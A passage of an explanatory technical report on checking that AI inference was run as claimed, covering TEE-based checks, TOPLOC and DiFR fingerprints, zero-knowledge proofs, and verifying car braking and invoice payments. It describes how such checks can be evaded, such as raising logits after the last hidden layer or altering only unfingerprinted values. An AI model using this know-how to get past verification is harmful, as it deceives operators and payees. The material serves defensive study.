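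Slalom ran VGG16 up to 20.3 times as fast as a TEE working alone. The lower end of the range given in the paper's abstract is 6 times, but the standard version of MobileNet, a network designed for phones, ran only 3.6 times as fast. An unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as the TEE, so even Slalom's best result was less than half the GPU's speed. Tramèr and Boneh used 2018 hardware whose TEE had only 128 megabytes of protected memory, and the ratios could be quite different today.

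The operator still has to trust the TEE's hardware, the code inside it and its source of random numbers. Attestation can identify this code, but the attack by Chuang and colleagues shows that someone with physical access may be able to forge the attestation report. A random number generator with a hidden pattern, like the one Dahiya and colleagues built, could let the attacker predict s.

Applying the method to language models is harder. Their attention operation multiplies tensors that the model has just computed, so the TEE can't prepare that part of the test in advance. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) proposes a check for attention that works with floating-point numbers, but this reintroduces a tolerance for rounding error, and any change within that tolerance passes the check.

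### Fingerprints of intermediate results

A verifier who checks a language model by rerunning it would ideally compare the intermediate results as well as the text. But these results are a lot of data to send, since the last hidden layer of Llama 3.1 8B alone produces 262 kilobytes for every 32 tokens. The provider can instead send a fingerprint, a much smaller summary of the results, with the answer.

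*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces the 262 kilobytes to 258 bytes. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest of the layer's 4,096 values, because rounding affects the largest values least. It encodes their positions and sizes as a polynomial through all 128 points, because the coefficients take less space than the points. The verifier reruns the model on the finished text and compares the values. It rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 differ in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its rough size, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average.

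Honest runs with different GPUs and attention routines produced at most 28 such mismatches. A hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and a different model at least 125. The method made no errors in these tests. Creating the fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking it took 81 milliseconds. Ong and colleagues expect that minor prompt changes or slight additional training would be much harder to detect.

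TOPLOC does not use the other 3,968 values. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes attacking this kind of fingerprint by changing only the smaller values. The fingerprint stays the same, but the text can differ sharply.

A more basic weakness is that the fingerprint can't detect tampering after the last hidden layer, which is enough to alter the payment. Suppose malicious code raises the logits for the digits 9082 at that point. The verifier feeds the finished answer, including 9082, into a clean model. Both models have read the same text, so their hidden values match and the answer passes. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a fingerprint shows the model could have processed the text but doesn't show that the model generated it.

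Token-DiFR checks the provider's choice of each token. Language model software commonly adds a random number gᵢ, multiplied by a temperature setting T, to each logit ℓᵢ and picks the token with the highest total, ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ. If the provider and the verifier start from the same random seed, they get the same random numbers. The verifier scores each token the provider reported by subtracting that token's total from the highest total.

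For example, suppose T is 1. The digit "4" has a logit of 9.0 and a random number of 0.3, and "9" has a logit of 2.0 and a random number of 1.1. The totals are 9.3 and 3.1, so a provider that reports "9" gets a score of 6.2. An honest provider usually scores 0. In the tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly.

Token-DiFR detected models that stored weights at 4-bit precision with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. These results come from average scores, which are suited to catching a provider that consistently takes shortcuts, but a single false digit with a score of 6.2 would raise the average over 5,000 tokens by only about 0.001. An operator who wants to protect individual payments should probably look at the highest score instead. Karvonen and colleagues found that giving more weight to rare, large deviations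 helped detect rare bugs.

If the provider doesn't let customers set the seed, they can request answers at temperature 0, where the random numbers have no effect. But malicious code could then compute answers correctly at temperature 0 and tamper with answers at other temperatures.

Karvonen and colleagues also propose Activation-DiFR, which compresses all of a layer's values with a random projection, so the fingerprint doesn't depend only on the largest ones. It detected the 4-bit models from two tokens. In the hardest comparison, where an A100 produced the answers and an H200 checked them, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to detect a subtle loss of precision with an AUC of 0.999, while TOPLOC needed 32. But it too checks only the hidden values, so it would miss the raised logits.

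Each of these methods requires the verifier to have the weights and a clean stack to run them on, so customers of a proprietary model can't use them, although the model's owner could use them to check its own servers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a scheme in which the client needs only a commitment to the weights. The provider commits to every intermediate value, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals the values and weights along a path through the network. The client checks the path in about 12 milliseconds. The proof is about 3.4 megabytes. Because the path is only a sample of the computation, the client can miss a change outside it.

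### Zero-knowledge proofs

A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that an output was computed from committed weights without revealing the weights. The customer needs neither a copy of the model nor a TEE.

The proving software rewrites the network as equations between integers and encodes the inputs, weights and intermediate results as polynomials. If any value is false, two polynomials that should be equal are different. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points, so a verifier that compares them at one point chosen at random from 10¹⁸ has at most a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of missing the difference. Freivalds' test also relies on the fact that a false equation rarely passes a random check.

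Verifying a proof is fairly quick, but producing one is slow. The fastest result below is from *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system that proves how a model was trained and also proves the operations of a forward pass.

| System | Model | Reported time for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| zkTorch, cited by Karvonen and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2,646 seconds per token |
| zkLLM, cited by Karvonen and colleagues | Llama 2, 13 billion | 986 seconds for the commitment and 803 for the proof |
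| zkLLM, in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because the systems don't all prove the same operations. Ong and colleagues list the 803 seconds as the time to check a zkLLM proof, but Karvonen and colleagues say it is the time to produce one. They are probably right, since checking the proof for the smaller Llama model took 2.36 seconds.

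*zkLLMPoT* reports that proving took only 8.3 times as long for a model 104 times as large, which is encouraging. The smallest model took 15.7 seconds. For models with slightly over a billion parameters, the softmax function inside attention took up more than half of the proving time.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extends proofs to models with 70 billion parameters, the largest size reported here, by proving only a sample of the layers. It always proves the input and output ends of the network, but it checks every step only if the sample includes every chunk of layers. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, so different machines can work in parallel and the total time depends on the slowest layer. It reports proofs of about 7 kilobytes per layer, but only for fairly narrow networks, with at most 768 values per token in each layer.

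A customer who accepts such a proof relies on the cryptography, the verification program and the commitment. The tool that turns the model into equations is also a compiler. If it adds a backdoor like ImpNet's before the provider computes the commitment, every later proof will still be valid. The same is true if the backdoor was already in the weights. Yao and colleagues note that most of these systems replace floating-point numbers with integers, so unless the auditor tested the integer version, the proof applies to a slightly different model from the one tested.

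### From a verified computation to a verified action

A valid proof shows that a committed model produced an output from a particular input, but not that the input came from the sensor. If a malicious device driver replaces the camera's picture of a pedestrian with one of an empty road before proof generation begins, the answer "clear road" is correct for that picture and the proof is valid.

The camera could prevent this by signing each frame with a key stored in its own hardware. It would also have to sign the time or a frame number, because an attacker could otherwise replay an old picture, as Stuxnet replayed old sensor readings. The verifier would then check that the proof refers to the newest signed frame. A signature would expose an attack on the cable between the camera and the computer, such as RoboTack, but not a sticker on a stop sign, because the camera would be signing a genuine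 picture of the altered sign.

The proof also doesn't show that the output reached the actuator, the part that moves the brakes or steering. Other software turns the logits into a command. If that software runs on the compromised computer, malicious code can change the command after the check or skip the check. To prevent this, the brake controller would have to verify the proof itself and compute the command from the proven output, or accept only commands signed by a separate processor that had done both.

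For payments, the separate payment service could verify that the approved model produced account number 4417 from a particular invoice, and then send the order to the bank itself. The invoice could be forged, so the service would still need its own list of suppliers.

None of these methods guarantees that the computation will return a result. If a malicious device driver withholds the result, there is nothing to verify, and the car depends on its independent safety controller.

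### Time to check and time to act

The car in the earlier braking example travels at 45 kilometres an hour and needs about 26 metres to stop. The table shows how far it would travel during some of the reported checking times. These times are for language models, which are usually larger than a car's network.

| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying the proof of one path through the network | 12 milliseconds | 0.16 metres |
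| Checking a TOPLOC fingerprint | 81 milliseconds | 1 metre |
| Verifying a zkLLM proof | 2.36 seconds | 30 metres |
| Producing a zkLLM proof | 388 seconds | 4.9 kilometres |

Yao and colleagues put proving times at tens of seconds even for small image classifiers, which is far too slow for driving. Checking only a sample of frames doesn't help much either. With a 1 percent sample, malware that hides a pedestrian for 14 frames would escape 87 percent of the time, and even a successful check might finish after the collision. Slalom's approach suits a car better because the TEE checks each product before the network continues. Tramèr and Boneh measured how many pictures Slalom processes per second, not its longest delay, so a carmaker would have to test whether every answer arrives within the 33 milliseconds available for each frame.

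Payments allow much more time for checking. If the company holds each payment for 24 hours, it can rerun the model on all 2,000 invoices on a separate stack before it sends any money. Generating zero-knowledge proofs for the same invoices, at 388 seconds each, would take one machine about nine days, so the company would need about nine machines to finish within the holding period.
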